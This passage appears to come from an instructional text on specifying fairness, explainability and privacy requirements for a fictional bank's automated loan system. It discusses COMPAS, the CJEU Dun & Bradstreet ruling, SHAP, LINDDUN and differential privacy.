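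The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same default rate or the bank predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, in every group, 10% of the people with a score of 0.1 default, for example. The average score in each group then equals the group's default rate *p*. If future repayers have the same average score *x* in both groups, and future defaulters have the same average score *y*, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p* must hold for both groups. With two different values of *p*, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

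This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity.

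Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had measured correctly. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but a large imbalance in error rates remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

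This doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that unequal error rates do harm if a high-risk rating leads to a stricter penalty. The 51% and 39% may also be distorted. Kusner and colleagues point out, about crime data in general, that arrest records show only whom the police caught, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood raises its apparent crime rate.

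### The rewritten requirement

The bank still has to choose a notion. Approval rates seem the best basis for its main requirement, because it can measure them for every applicant. To allow for objective criteria, it can compare men and women with a similar ability to repay, which is a conditional form of demographic parity. The requirement might then read:

> This requirement covers consumers legally resident in the EU who submit a complete online application. In each calendar quarter, the loan system's approval rates for women and men in this group shall differ by at most five percentage points within the upper repayment band and within the lower one. The bank shall count final decisions, including those of loan officers. It shall assign bands using only income, existing debt payments and missed payments in the past two years.

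This requirement covers the four elements and adds a measure (the difference in approval rates), a threshold (five points), a population (complete online applications) and a time window (a quarter). Because it counts final decisions, it would have revealed the gap that the loan officers caused. It covers only one protected characteristic, so the bank needs similar requirements for nationality, age and the other characteristics. For some of them, such as ethnicity, data protection law may prevent the bank from collecting the necessary data. Splitting applicants into bands also leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a small lender may need a longer window.

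Another choice is whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. Hardt and colleagues describe a formal version of the US "80% rule", which finds disparate impact when one group's approval rate is 80% or less of the other's. Rates of 70% and 58% pass this test, because 58 is 83% of 70, but their 12-point difference exceeds a five-point limit. Rates of 10% and 7% fail the test, because 7 is 70% of 10, but their three-point difference is within the limit. A five-point limit is therefore weak protection if the bank approves few applicants.

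The requirement would also miss one of the problems that Hardt and colleagues raised, since the bank could approve enough women while turning down those most likely to repay. The data scientists could guard against this with a supporting requirement on the model, a form of equal opportunity restricted to past borrowers: among past borrowers who repaid, the shares of men and women with an estimated risk below 4% shall differ by at most three percentage points.

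### Proxies and the money-laundering score

Removing sex from the credit model's inputs would not be enough to meet these requirements, because other attributes can act as proxies for it. Ramadan and colleagues cite Amazon's free-delivery service, which in 2016 excluded some African American neighbourhoods even though the software did not use customers' ethnicity.

Removing a protected characteristic from a fair model can make it unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive customers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses car colour but not ethnicity will overcharge this group, while one that uses both can correct for the group's taste in cars.

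A bank can't ban every proxy. Income correlates with age and sex, but the bank has good reason to use it in lending decisions. The bank has to list the attributes it considers justified before anyone can judge the model's inputs, because whether a proxy is acceptable depends on that list.

Some correlations reflect society, and others arise because a system has already processed protected data. *Model-based Discrimination Analysis* (Ramadan, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) describes a bank that forbids discrimination between loan applicants by citizenship. The bank also offers free money transfers to international merchants and sends job announcements to domestic customers with an education in accounting. If the loan software reads the customer database, a record of free transfers reveals that an applicant is foreign. A domestic customer with an accounting education and none of the other recorded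 attributes has a two-thirds chance of being a woman, so the data can also indicate sex. The paper leaves open how strong a correlation must be to count as discrimination by proxy, so a bank would have to set its own threshold.

The identity check in the loan system causes a similar problem. Ramadan and colleagues describe bank software that uses nationality, place of birth and residency to produce a money-laundering risk score. Banks have a legal justification for this use, because they must know their customers. But the score also goes to a second component that sets how much credit to offer.

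In the fictional bank, an applicant with an estimated default risk of 3% gets automatic approval if her identity score is 60, but has to convince a loan officer if it is 75. Her nationality may have made the difference, although the credit model never received it. The bank could add this requirement: "The identity score shall determine only whether an applicant passes the identity check, and neither the credit model nor the loan officer shall receive it." Someone outside the lending department would then have to handle high scores. A limit on the approval gap between nationalities could reveal a problem, but this requirement addresses the cause. An engineer can check it by tracing where the score goes.

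### Methods for writing and checking fairness requirements

Writing these requirements took knowledge of lending, law and statistics, and few people know all three. According to *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), knowledge about fairness is spread across legal, ethical and technical fields, and the resulting requirements are often underspecified or impossible to verify. Researchers have proposed several methods to help, but most cover only part of the work.

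Goal models break a broad aim down into narrower ones. Farahani and colleagues developed a way to elicit fairness goals that allows for changes in the system over time. Ramadan and colleagues note that the method still produces goals, which may be subjective and uncertain. An analyst might use it to get from "treat applicants fairly" to "avoid unjustified differences between men and women", but not to a limit of five points per quarter.

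Templates, which are fixed text with blanks for the engineer to fill in, help with the wording. Ramadan and colleagues plan to adapt a template system called MASTER to fairness. A template with blanks for the protected group and the notion of fairness would have shown what "treated fairly" left out, but the engineer would still need to know how to fill in the blanks.

They hope to supply that knowledge through a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them. It might record that income can be a proxy for age, or that a law protects a particular characteristic. One graph would hold general knowledge about fairness, and another would cover a single field such as lending. They borrow the idea from security engineering, where researchers built a graph that triggers updates to requirements when someone finds a weakness in an encryption algorithm.

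Such updates would be useful in lending, where the law can change quickly. Ramadan and colleagues mention the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a law that a loan requirement should follow. In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing claims about disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in the regulation that implements the Act (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A knowledge graph could flag every requirement that cites that regulation, but the bank would still have to decide whether to keep its limits. The graph and the fairness templates were only a plan when Ramadan and colleagues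 published their position paper in 2025, so there was no evidence yet that they work.

*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) presents a working tool for a later step, turning a chosen notion of fairness into an exact formula. Its metamodel is a common format for fairness definitions. It describes a situation by its agents (such as applicants), its resources (such as loans) and the attributes of each. An outcome records who receives what, and a fairness measure scores that outcome from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

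In their loan example, Alice, Bob and Carol belong to one demographic group, and David, Eve and Frank to another. Bob, Carol, Eve and Frank have an attribute essential for a loan. If the lender approves Alice, Bob, Eve and Frank, it approves two of the three people in each group and satisfies group fairness. It fails individual fairness, because Bob gets a loan and Carol doesn't, although both have the essential attribute. Approving Bob, Carol, Eve and Frank would satisfy both. The format makes it easy to compare definitions, and the open-source software can calculate them.

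The format can't show whether a formula expresses what its writer meant. The 2025 paper's own measure for COMPAS gets closer to 1 as false alarms become more concentrated in one group, although 1 is supposed to mean fair. An extended version, *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026), applies the format to Australia's child-care subsidy. Dividing the budget equally between families would give each about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally between children would give about 896 per child, so larger families would prefer the second. The metamodel can express both rules but gives no basis for choosing between them. Mendez and Kampik acknowledge that they rely on toy examples or general measures, and that they haven't studied how readable their notation is.

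*MBFair* (Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed of these methods for checking a design before anyone writes the code. MBFair translates a design drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, into statements in temporal logic, which describes what can happen as a system runs. Software then checks whether the design could treat two people differently because of a protected characteristic. Ramadan and colleagues applied MBFair to a bank's services, a delivery system and a loan system. In a user study, they estimated a 46% chance that analysts who examined the diagrams by hand would overlook real discrimination. This is good evidence that analysts need help, but weaker evidence of how much MBFair helps them.

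MBFair handles only explicit if-then-else rules and individual fairness. At the fictional bank, it could check the rule that sends applicants with high identity scores to an officer, but not the credit model or the five-point limit. *Fairify* covers part of what MBFair cannot, because it can check individual fairness in a neural network without training data or correct answers. Ramadan and colleagues also propose checking the data flows around a learned component and treating the component itself as a black box. In their example, a loan system sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and the rest to another. If income is a proxy for age, an engineer can spot the risk from the diagram alone.

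### Does choosing a metric hide a moral choice?

None of these methods settles which notion of fairness is right. A precise definition also makes it easier to fall into the formalism trap, because people may forget that someone chose the definition. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises this sort of concern about individual fairness, which depends on what makes two people similar. The repayment bands in the bank's requirement also look like a technical detail, but they rest on a moral judgement that a low income is a legitimate reason for refusal, whatever caused it. Practitioners don't agree on such judgements either. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) notes that definitions of fairness requirements can vary even within one domain.

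The usual reply is that someone still has to make the choice when a requirement is vague. If the bank asks only for fair treatment, a data scientist will still pick a threshold and a set of inputs, probably without telling anyone. A precise requirement at least gives people something to object to. Mendez and Kampik accept that fairness measures are subjective, but think they can still be defined rigorously. Dwork and colleagues go further and want the measure of similarity to be public and open to continual revision. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, instead of the company that makes the decisions choosing it.

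This reply seems right, but only if people outside the project can see the choice. An applicant can't object to a limit in an internal document. The bank could more credibly say it chose openly if it published the requirement, its reasons for using income and for allowing five points, and each quarter's results.

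## Writing an explainability requirement: who must understand what, and for what purpose

An applicant who wants to object to a loan refusal needs to know why the bank refused her. A requirement that "the loan system shall be explainable" wouldn't guarantee that she finds out. The bank could claim to meet it by publishing the credit model's code, which some engineers but hardly any applicants could follow.

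### Explainable to whom, and about what

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who demand explainability often leave unclear what they mean. Their definition makes explainability relative, so an engineer has to name the system, the target group, the context, the explanandum (what needs explaining) and the aspect of it that matters. A version for the bank might read: "The loan system must be explainable to refused applicants, when they read the decision letter at home, with respect to the main reasons for the refusal." Publishing the code would not meet this requirement.

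The definition still depends on what counts as an explanation. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) say that something explains a matter to a group only if any representative member who takes it in then understands the matter. They imagine a car navigation system that directs a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction. Its log of traffic messages contains the reason, an accident, but only an engineer could read the log. A symbol on the map would explain the detour to the driver.

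They also distinguish understanding something from merely feeling that one does. The difference is hard to measure, because even success at a task doesn't prove understanding. An engineer given a ready-made fix may repair a bug without understanding it. Similarly, if the bank's applicants called the letter "clear" in a survey, that would be weak evidence that they understand it. This also makes explainability a system-level requirement, because nobody can check it without the people who are supposed to understand.

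Researchers have revised the definition several times. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), Chazette and colleagues thought it left open what needed explaining, and Balasubramaniam and colleagues later turned the definitions into four questions: who needs the explanation, what it covers, in what situation, and who or what gives it. In *Towards explainability as a functional requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) dispute the "non-functional" label. SWEBOK's test gives similar grounds for disputing that label for fairness.

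*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines four of the definitions. Under the combined definition, an explanation only has to contribute to understanding, because people often need several exchanges to understand something. It also has a stated goal, and it may come from a different system than the one it explains. The last point suits the bank, where the letter software has to explain decisions made by a model or a loan officer.

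Leue and colleagues would also require the information to be provably correct and to help people measurably. Requiring measurable help is useful because it leads to an acceptance criterion. Provable correctness is harder to achieve for a learned model. The bank can prove which data went into the credit model and what estimate came out, but any short explanation of that estimate is likely to simplify. Leue and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two imagined traffic situations, so it rests more on argument than on evidence.

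*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes an explainability requirement well written, drawing on a literature review, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. Its guideline lists ten properties, most of which would improve any requirement, such as covering only one aspect and being verifiable. Under the guideline, a complete explainability requirement states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. The practitioners also ranked correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need.

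They built the guideline into a writing tool that uses a language model. Six practitioners took 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it. All six wrote without the tool first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers then rated the two sets of requirements about equally. One of the worst requirements produced with the tool was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were hard, when the explanations should appear or how to check them. The tool can improve the wording, but the writer still has to supply the knowledge about users.

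### Different purposes need different requirements

The purpose of an explanation usually goes unwritten, according to *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists debugging, auditing, working with the system, overseeing or contesting its decisions, and preserving people's dignity as purposes. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many relied on coarse notions of explanation.

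Suppose a credit bureau has confused an applicant with someone of the same name. Her file shows monthly payments of €450 on other loans, although she has none. The credit model estimates her risk at 14%, and the software refuses her.

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What this person needs to find out | What the requirement should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Data scientist | Whether the model reacts sensibly to debt payments | Access to the inputs and internal workings behind any estimate |
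| Audit | Auditor or regulator | How often wrong records lead to refusals, and for whom | A record of every decision that an outsider can reproduce |
| Working with the system | Loan officer | Whether to rely on the estimate for a similar applicant whom the software refers | The evidence behind the estimate, in a form the officer can check |
| Contesting a decision | Applicant | That the bank counted loans she doesn't have | The personal data used and their effect, in plain language |
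| Dignity | Applicant | That software judged her, and who is answerable for it | Notice that the bank uses a model, and a person to speak to |

One document can't serve all of these people, because an auditor needs far more detail than an applicant can use. Dignity is the hardest purpose to write a requirement for. Many people would think the applicant deserved an explanation even if it had little practical use to her, because the bank's data were right and she could do nothing to change the outcome. But a requirement can secure only outward signs of respect, such as a named contact.

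### What SHAP and LIME produce

Developers often start with explanation software they already know. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* and found that they frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand their models. These are feature-attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. For other audiences, the practitioners typically used more tailored approaches.

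LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The numbers in that formula show how strongly each input affects the estimate for people very similar to this applicant, but they may not hold for anyone else.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the credit model had only two inputs, debt payments and missed payments. In a simplified version of the method, the software takes either, both or neither of these values from the applicant's file and uses an average applicant's data for the rest.

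| Data taken from the applicant's file | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6% |
| Debt payments only | 9% |
| Missed payments only | 8% |
| Both | 14% |

Adding her debt payments first raises the estimate by three points, from 6% to 9%. Adding them after her missed payments raises it by six, from 8% to 14%. SHAP takes the average, so debt payments contribute 4.5 points. Missed payments add two points when added first and five when added second, so they contribute 3.5. Together, the contributions equal the eight-point difference between her estimate and the average applicant's.

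A data scientist could learn something from these numbers, but an applicant who read "debt payments: +4.5" would learn almost nothing. The number compares her with an average applicant, while the bank refused her because her estimated risk was above a 12% limit. It also doesn't give the effect of a change, since average debt payments would lower her estimated risk by six points, to 8%, rather than by 4.5. Because the chart omits the €450, she couldn't spot the bureau's mistake. SHAP describes only the credit model, so it leaves out the thresholds, the identity check and anything a loan officer did.

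Attribution methods can also disagree. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Habiba and colleagues, interviewed 25 data scientists about such disagreements and then measured them across several datasets and models. If two methods rank an applicant's data differently, a bank could choose whichever list of reasons looks better.

The bank could instead write: "We counted payments of €450 a month on other loans. If they had been €150, a loan officer would have considered your application." (The average applicant pays €150, and using that figure would bring the estimate down to 8%.) An applicant with no other loans would see at once that the bank had made a mistake.

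### What the law requires after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Lawyers argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled the main question in February 2025, in a case about a credit score.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna saw clear signs that the company's information was also wrong, since the score it had sent her indicated very good credit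 standing.

The Vienna court's expert thought that the woman who had been scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a year's worth of other scores so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The court reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. It must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description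 of every step meets this standard.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, as the sentence about €450 and €150 does. A SHAP chart on its own would probably not meet this requirement, because most customers couldn't interpret it.

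If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, which would include the bank's automatic refusals. It can still apply when a human makes the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, the CJEU ruled in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. If the bank's loan officers nearly always followed the model's estimate, it would be risky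 to assume that their involvement removed the duty to explain. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation.

### Requirements for the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

The GDPR right that the CJEU interpreted applies when a customer asks for the information. The bank could save applicants the trouble by putting the explanation in the decision letter:

> When the software automatically refuses an application, the decision letter shall list the personal data the software used, with their values, and mark those that counted most against the applicant. It shall also give at least one change in those data that would have led to a different outcome, and name that outcome. In a test, 50 adults with no training in finance shall each receive a fictional applicant's true details and a letter containing one wrong figure. At least 80% of them shall find the error and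 say how to challenge it.

These are separate requirements because a letter can meet one and fail another. An engineer can check the second by changing the data and rerunning the application through the whole system. The bank would have to exclude useless suggestions, such as being ten years older. It should also record why it chose 80%. Refusals by loan officers need their own requirement because the reasons must come from the officer, not the model.

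The best guide to the loan officer's needs is a study of doctors' work. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a team in Norway that had built a model to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say. So the team showed them predictions without explanations and watched what they asked for. When the model put one infant's risk at 1% and the clinicians were slightly worried, a specialist wanted to know what in the video the prediction was based on, to find out whether the clinicians and the model were "thinking alike".

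The developers then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video, which let clinicians replay the stretches with a high predicted risk and judge for themselves. For one infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist watched the video again and made a further assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

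Sporsem and colleagues call this kind of need an evaluative requirement. The system has to present its evidence so that experts can compare its output with their own judgement. It doesn't have to show how the model works inside, which surprised the team's explainability specialist. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and it shows that the graph won the clinicians' trust, not that it improved their decisions. It still gives the bank a good model to copy:

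> For each referred application, the system shall show the estimated risk only after the loan officer has entered a provisional decision. It shall then show the records that raised or lowered the estimate most, and let the officer open each one. In a test with 40 past files, ten of which contain a wrong record, the officers shall find at least eight of the errors.

The Norwegian team also withheld each prediction until the clinicians had decided on treatment, although it did so to protect the infants. Withholding the estimate until officers had made a provisional decision would help the bank check the assumption that they form their own view of a file. If they nearly always changed their decision to match the estimate, the bank would know the assumption was false.

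The bank would probably learn more about what people need by watching applicants read a draft letter than by asking what they would like in it. Observation worked in Norway, and Obaidi and colleagues warn that people tend to say yes when offered an explanation because the drawbacks don't occur to them. They also report an earlier comparison in which interviews yielded more explanation needs for the time spent than surveys or focus groups, but that comparison didn't include observation.

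An auditor needs completeness more than plain language:

> For any decision in the past five years, the bank shall give an auditor, within two working days, the input data, the versions of the model and the business rules, the estimated risk, the outcome and any reasons that a loan officer recorded. When the auditor runs the stored data through the stored versions, the software shall produce the same estimate and the same automatic decision or referral.

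The auditor could use these records to count how many refusals depended on data that the bureau later corrected. The bank would have to justify the loss of privacy from keeping every applicant's data for five years.

### Two experiments on whether policies produce useful explanations

Many organisations rely on a written policy to get such explanations from their developers. In a paper published in 2025 and revised in 2026, Nahar and colleagues tested this approach in two experiments with 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Each student spent about eight hours designing explanations for an imaginary device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics or patients' homes. A model grades the disease from 0 to 4 based on an image of the eye and the patient's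 age and gender.

The students received the model, a dataset and a policy. They had to write a global explanation, such as a handbook, and an explanation of an individual diagnosis, such as a handout for the patient. Beforehand, they had 160 minutes of lectures on explainability and transparency, two readings and an 80-minute lab session, mostly on technical methods.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of the policy. Three versions were a single sentence calling for plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system was in use, the name of whoever was responsible, and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three added a detailed list, including the system's limitations, the personal data behind each decision, a way to report harm, and language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. At each length, one version gave its purpose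 as effective collaboration between people and AI, one gave it as the dignity of individuals, and one stated no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades.

The wording made little difference. Students given the detailed list were only slightly more likely to describe the model's limitations, and the stated purpose had no detectable effect. Students in all six groups tended to report the model's accuracy, even when their policy didn't ask for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible, although every version asked for that. Many claimed to comply when they clearly hadn't. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), an early report on this experiment, found that 58% of students with the short policy claimed their explanations served its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. The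 longer list may have distracted students from the purpose, or made them more aware of what they had missed.

In the second experiment, the other 70 students all received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on complying with it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses and volunteers and the handout for patients. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked but stayed low for some. Only 20% of students reported the personal data used in a decision, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four individual explanations met the reading level, and no student met it in both documents.

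Nahar and colleagues also judged whether the explanations would be any use to nurses and patients. They found four common failures.

| Failure | How common it was | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligible or technically wrong | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations | A printed list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels in an image |
| Understandable only with machine-learning expertise | 88% of all explanations | A highlighted image with no account of what the highlighting meant |
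| Understandable only with medical expertise | 22% of individual explanations for patients | The word "neovascularization" with no definition |
| No connection to how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations | A diagnosis with no advice on what to do next |

Grading made a statistically significant difference only to the last failure, and mainly in the handbooks. In the second experiment, 24% of handbooks and 79% of patient handouts still had this problem. The share of patient handouts that required machine-learning expertise only fell from 88% to 86% between the experiments. Grading therefore improved formal compliance much more than usefulness. The students could add a missing item when their grade depended on it, but most still wrote for people like themselves. One complained that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts."

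A few did much better with the same training and time. One handout named the disease, called it "a serious condition", described the danger to the patient's sight and urged the patient to see an eye specialist. Even the good handouts included material that the clinicians the researchers consulted would not have wanted, such as instructions for reading a highlighted image.

The participants were students, although 63% had experience in data science from an internship, research or a job, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. They resembled many developers early in their careers, and their recent lessons on explainability may have given them an advantage over working developers. But they had no access to clinicians or patients, and no designer or compliance officer to help them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on a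 policy alone to get useful explanations from developers, but they don't show that policies fail in companies where developers work with specialists and users.

The researchers also didn't assign enforcement at random. One semester's class worked without it and the next semester's with it. The second class also knew exactly whom to write for, so grading alone may not explain the rise in compliance. The lack of improvement in quality is more striking because that class had both a named audience and an enforced policy.

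The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without nurses or patients, after interviewing clinicians, patients and regulators. They acknowledge that they may have been harsher than ordinary readers. The students' grades didn't depend on whether a patient understood the handout. A requirement like the bank's test with 50 adults would make patients' understanding the condition for passing, but the experiments didn't test whether such a requirement would have led the students to write better handouts.

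## Writing privacy requirements for data, model and system

The bank has to keep every applicant's data for five years so that an auditor can reproduce old decisions. Privacy requirements usually restrict such storage. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, must collect no more than that purpose needs, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. To turn these duties into requirements, engineers need to know which data each duty covers, where those data are and who may use them, so they start by mapping where the data go.

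### From a data-flow diagram to requirements

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy problems in a design before anyone builds it. Deng, Wuyts and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *A Privacy Threat Analysis Framework*. An analyst diagrams the people, programs and data stores involved and the data that pass between them, then considers, at each point, the seven kinds of threat whose initials spell LINDDUN.

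| Threat | Example in the loan system |
|---|---|
| Linking records about one person | The identity vendor connects someone's applications to several banks |
| Identifying a nameless person | A data scientist recognises a neighbour from a postcode, job and income |
| Non-repudiation, or being unable to deny something | A withdrawn application stays on file as proof that someone needed money |
| Detecting that a record exists | The sign-in page reveals that an email address has an open application |
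| Data disclosure | A server log keeps copies of payslips |
| Unawareness | Applicants don't know that the vendor exists |
| Non-compliance with law or policy | The bank never deletes refused applications |

Take the message that the bank sends to the identity vendor. The vendor could link applications across banks, receive payslips it doesn't need, remain unknown to applicants and keep their details for years. Answering these four threats produces most of a requirement:

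> The loan system shall send the identity vendor only the applicant's name, date and place of birth, address and nationality. The vendor shall use them only for the identity check, shall not combine them with details from other banks, and shall delete them within 30 days. The application form shall name the vendor and explain what it does.

An engineer can check the first sentence by recording a day's messages and looking for other fields. The second sentence concerns another company's conduct, so the bank needs a contract to enforce it. Repeating the exercise at other points in the system gives the rest of the requirements.

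| Point in the data flow | Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Minimisation | The form shall ask only for items on an approved list, which gives a reason for each |
| Training data | Purpose | Data scientists shall use past loans only to build and test credit models |
| Loan officer's screen | Access | Officers shall be able to open only the applications referred to them |
| Server log | Logging | The log shall record the time and outcome of each step, but no contents of documents |
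| Audit archive | Retention | The bank shall keep decision records for five years, in a store that only auditors and two named employees can open |
| Every store | Erasure | Within 30 days of accepting an erasure request, the bank shall delete the person's data from every store on the diagram |

A tester could check several of these at once by submitting a test application with an invented surname, searching every store for that name, then requesting erasure and searching again. The searches might also find copies that nobody knew about. LINDDUN can't find such copies, because an analyst who leaves the server log off the diagram will find no threats there. The method also doesn't supply the numbers, so the bank has to choose 30 days itself and record why.

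Minimisation is harder for training data, because data scientists may not know which attributes they need until they have built the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, suggests an approach to a similar problem in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It recommends measures before collection, such as setting precise criteria and considering synthetic data, and measures afterwards, such as filtering and replacing names with codes. The bank could likewise justify a list of candidate attributes before training and promise to delete the unused ones from the training data within 30 days of releasing the model.

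### What a trained model can reveal

A model is supposed to learn general patterns, but it can also memorise individual records. Suppose only one past borrower was a self-employed pilot over 75 in a certain town, and she defaulted. A flexible enough model may learn her case as if it were a rule. A neighbour who entered the same details in an application and saw the result could then guess, without seeing her file, that she had defaulted.

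Language models can memorise text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early language model. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the passages came from a single training document.

A model can also reveal who was in its training data. Models often fit the records they learned from better than new ones, so an attacker who already knows someone's details can look for an unusually confident prediction. For most borrowers, this would reveal only that they once had a loan. But if the bank trained a model solely on customers in debt counselling, the attack would reveal that the person had been in counselling.

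### Differential privacy as a requirement

Differential privacy addresses both problems by limiting how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's data. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

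P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

If δ is 0, no model can be more than *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely with the person's data as without them, or the other way round. If an attacker initially thinks there is an even chance that the pilot was in the data, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The probability the attacker then assigns to the pilot having been in the data can't exceed *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>).

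| ε | Highest possible certainty, from an even start |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little. An attacker who started with a 1% suspicion could become 97% certain. These figures are worst cases, and a model with an ε of 8 may well resist every attack anyone tries. But the bank would then be relying on the limits of current attacks, which can improve, rather than on a mathematical guarantee.

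To achieve differential privacy, the training software usually calculates how each person's record would change the model, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. More noise gives a smaller ε, but usually a less accurate model.

A value of ε means little unless the requirement also specifies the unit it protects, such as a loan or a borrower. If the datasets *D* and *D′* differ by one loan, an ε of 1 protects a single loan, and the guarantee for a borrower with four loans weakens to an ε of 4. Most people would expect the unit to be the borrower.

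The requirement also has to limit δ, which allows for a small chance that the protection fails. A program that published each borrower's whole file with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with an ε of 0. With 8,000 borrowers and a δ of one in 10,000, this program would publish 0.8 files on average. A δ of one in a million would reduce this to 0.008, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

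Finally, the values add up over repeated releases. If the bank retrains the model every quarter on the same borrowers, with an ε of 1 each time, the total after two years can reach 8. More careful accounting often gives a lower total, but it still grows. A complete requirement might read:

> The procedure that trains the credit model shall satisfy differential privacy with a total ε of at most 2 and a total δ of at most one in a million. These limits shall cover everything in the training data about any one borrower, and all versions of the model trained on that borrower's data.

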